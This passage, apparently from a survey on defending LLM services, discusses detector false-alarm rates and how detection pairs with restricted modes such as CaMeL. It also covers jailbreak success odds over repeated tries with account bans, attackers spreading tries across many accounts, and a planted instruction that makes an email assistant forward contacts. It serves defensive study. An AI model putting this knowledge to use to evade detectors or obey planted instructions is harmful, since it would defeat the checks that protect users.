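- HERALD, a detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the model it monitored. It flagged no coding or school mathematics prompts but 2.9% to 6.1% of those in a set of general instructions.
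- In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a moderation system wrongly flagged 4.4% to 7.1% of 566 harmless examples. The version that caught the most harmful examples, 98.8%, also had the most false alarms.

These rates aren't comparable, because a test set can contain far more borderline cases than everyday traffic does. Small differences in the false-alarm rate still matter at scale. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those, or 950. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and about 500,000 at a rate of 5%.

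Computation is becoming less of an obstacle to detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* is one example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small models built for quick decisions, describes one that came within 1.6 points of the best commercial language model on a hate-speech test, at about 97% lower cost. The survey also explains why some failures are hard to detect from the output alone. An email that forwards a contact list may be what the user asked for or the result of a planted instruction, and a classifier can't distinguish the two without seeing the request.

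### Using detection and mitigation together

An assistant can continue a task after a detector raises an alarm. An email assistant could respond to a flagged message by switching to a restricted mode like CaMeL's, or by asking the user before it sends anything. A false alarm would then cause some delay or inconvenience instead of ending the task, so the detector could be more sensitive. CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished, but this would happen only on flagged messages. Since the detector will miss some attacks, the assistant still needs training or other protection that works without an alarm.

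Detection also helps a service stop attackers who keep trying, while mitigation alone lets them continue. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If a detector flags half of the tries and the service closes the account after three flags, the attacker gets about six tries on average, and the chance of success falls to roughly 11%. An attacker can get around this by using many accounts, but that takes more resources.

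The two layers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, a model that resists 95% of attacks and a detector that catches 90% would together let only 0.5% through. But an attacker who knows about both layers will search for an input that defeats them together, so developers need to test the complete system with attacks designed for it.
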